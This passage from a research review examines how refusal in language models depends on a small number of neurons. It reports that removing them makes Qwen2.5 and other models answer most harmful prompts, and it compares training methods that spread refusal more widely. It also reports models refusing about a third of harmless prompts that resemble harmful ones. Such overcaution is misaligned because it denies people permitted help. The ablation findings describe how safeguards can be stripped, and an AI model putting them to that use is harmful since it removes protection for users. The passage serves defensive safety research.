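### Inaccurate or easily removed

A refusal mechanism is inaccurate if it often misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones. It is easily removed if it works well in normal use but stops working when a few components are missing. In *No Single Neuron of Failure*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured failures on harmful requests with all neurons in place and after removing safety neurons. They also tested a third way of spreading refusal, which keeps the 8,000 neurons that contribute most to refusal switched off throughout training and randomly switches off 15 per cent of the others at each step.

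The table gives the number of harmful prompts, out of 313, that Qwen2.5 models answered unsafely before and after neuron removal.

| Parameters | Original model | Ordinary safety training | Distributed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 60 → 248 | 5 → 175 | 1 → 30 |
| 3 billion | 66 → 252 | 5 → 203 | 0 → 10 |
| 7 billion | 14 → 279 | 0 → 245 | 0 → 9 |
| 14 billion | 5 → 270 | 0 → 255 | 0 → 18 |

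With ordinary safety training, the largest model made no mistakes in normal use but gave unsafe answers to 255 prompts when neurons were removed. A test of normal use could not have distinguished it from the model with distributed training. That model scored 83 per cent on mathematics, compared with 79 for the original, but the model with ordinary safety training scored 82, so most of the gain probably came from the extra training data.

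Ordinary safety training sometimes leaves refusal less concentrated. In the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, it reduced the number of failures after neuron removal from 176 to 22. Xie and colleagues' method reduced the number to 7.

Spreading refusal over many components doesn't make it accurate, either. Nguyen and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma 2 9B to imitate example answers and another to prefer good answers to bad ones. In both copies, refusal was spread fairly evenly over the components they tested. On a set of jailbreak prompts, the copy trained to imitate failed 44 per cent of the time and the copy trained on preferences failed 3 per cent of the time. Both refused about a third of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

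Adjusting a single attention head did little to make the first copy safer, probably because its other heads compensated. Redundancy can therefore hinder a developer's corrections as well as an attacker's changes. None of the training methods Nguyen and colleagues studied produced a model that distributed refusal across components, kept its general ability and could still be corrected with small edits.

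### Whether ordinary skills depend on as few neurons

Changing a few neurons can disable refusal, but this may not be unusual, since other skills also seem to depend on a small share of a model's neurons. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) examined language models specialised in mathematics or code. Removing the roughly 10 per cent of neurons most specific to the task made performance collapse, while removing 30 to 35 per cent of the less important neurons left much of it intact. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found that about 100 to 500 neurons in each of the later layers were enough for nearly all of a model's performance in addition and subtraction. Removing them quickly damaged its arithmetic, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

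In an extreme case, *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that switching off three of the more than 1.1 billion neurons in a 72-billion-parameter model destroyed its language, mathematics, code and factual recall. Safety is evidently not the only behavior that depends on very few neurons. But a model without these three neurons is useless, whereas a model can lose refusal and keep most of its other abilities, which makes refusal a greater practical concern.

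*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tests more directly whether concentration causes fragility. It compares small networks trained on the same modular-addition task, some relying on a few neurons and others spreading the work evenly. The distributed networks tolerated the loss of their most important neurons better. But when the researchers first removed the neurons with the weakest outgoing connections, the concentrated networks stayed above 90 per cent accuracy until 62 per cent of their neurons were gone, compared with 20 per cent for the distributed networks. A concentrated mechanism is therefore fragile if someone targets the neurons it uses, but it can survive compression that removes only weakly connected neurons.

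None of these studies ran the same removal test on refusal and an unrelated behaviour in the same language model. Researchers could train one copy of a model to refuse harmful requests and another to decline harmless requests for poems, using the same number of examples for each, and then remove the same share of the most important neurons from each copy. If both behaviours failed equally easily, the likely cause would be short, late training rather than anything special about safety.

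### What is known of larger models

Most of the evidence on refusal comes from open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Within that range, larger Qwen2.5 models made fewer mistakes than smaller ones in normal use, but failed at least as often after neuron removal.

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), the researchers removed safety neurons from models that process both images and text. In a model with 32 billion parameters, this lowered the refusal rate on text prompts by 28 percentage points when they counted stock phrases, but by only 4.5 points when a judge assessed the answers. In a version with 2 billion parameters, the rate fell by 22.5 and 21 points. The neurons removed from the larger model mostly affected how it worded a refusal. Its decision to refuse may be spread more widely, or the search may have missed the neurons responsible. Size probably isn't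 the only reason for the gap between the two measures, since a newer model with 9 billion parameters had a similar one, 30.5 points against 7.5.

The choice of measure could therefore affect other results. In their neuron-removal test, Coalson and Hong identified refusals by their opening words, so some responses they counted as failures to refuse may have been refusals in unusual wording. Xie and colleagues used a judge model and had people review its decisions, which makes their figures for the Qwen2.5 models more reliable.

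Coalson and Hong left out models trained to reason at length before answering, whose refusals may work differently. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that a small set of attention heads in these models suppresses refusal. Disabling those heads made the models refuse harmful requests more often.
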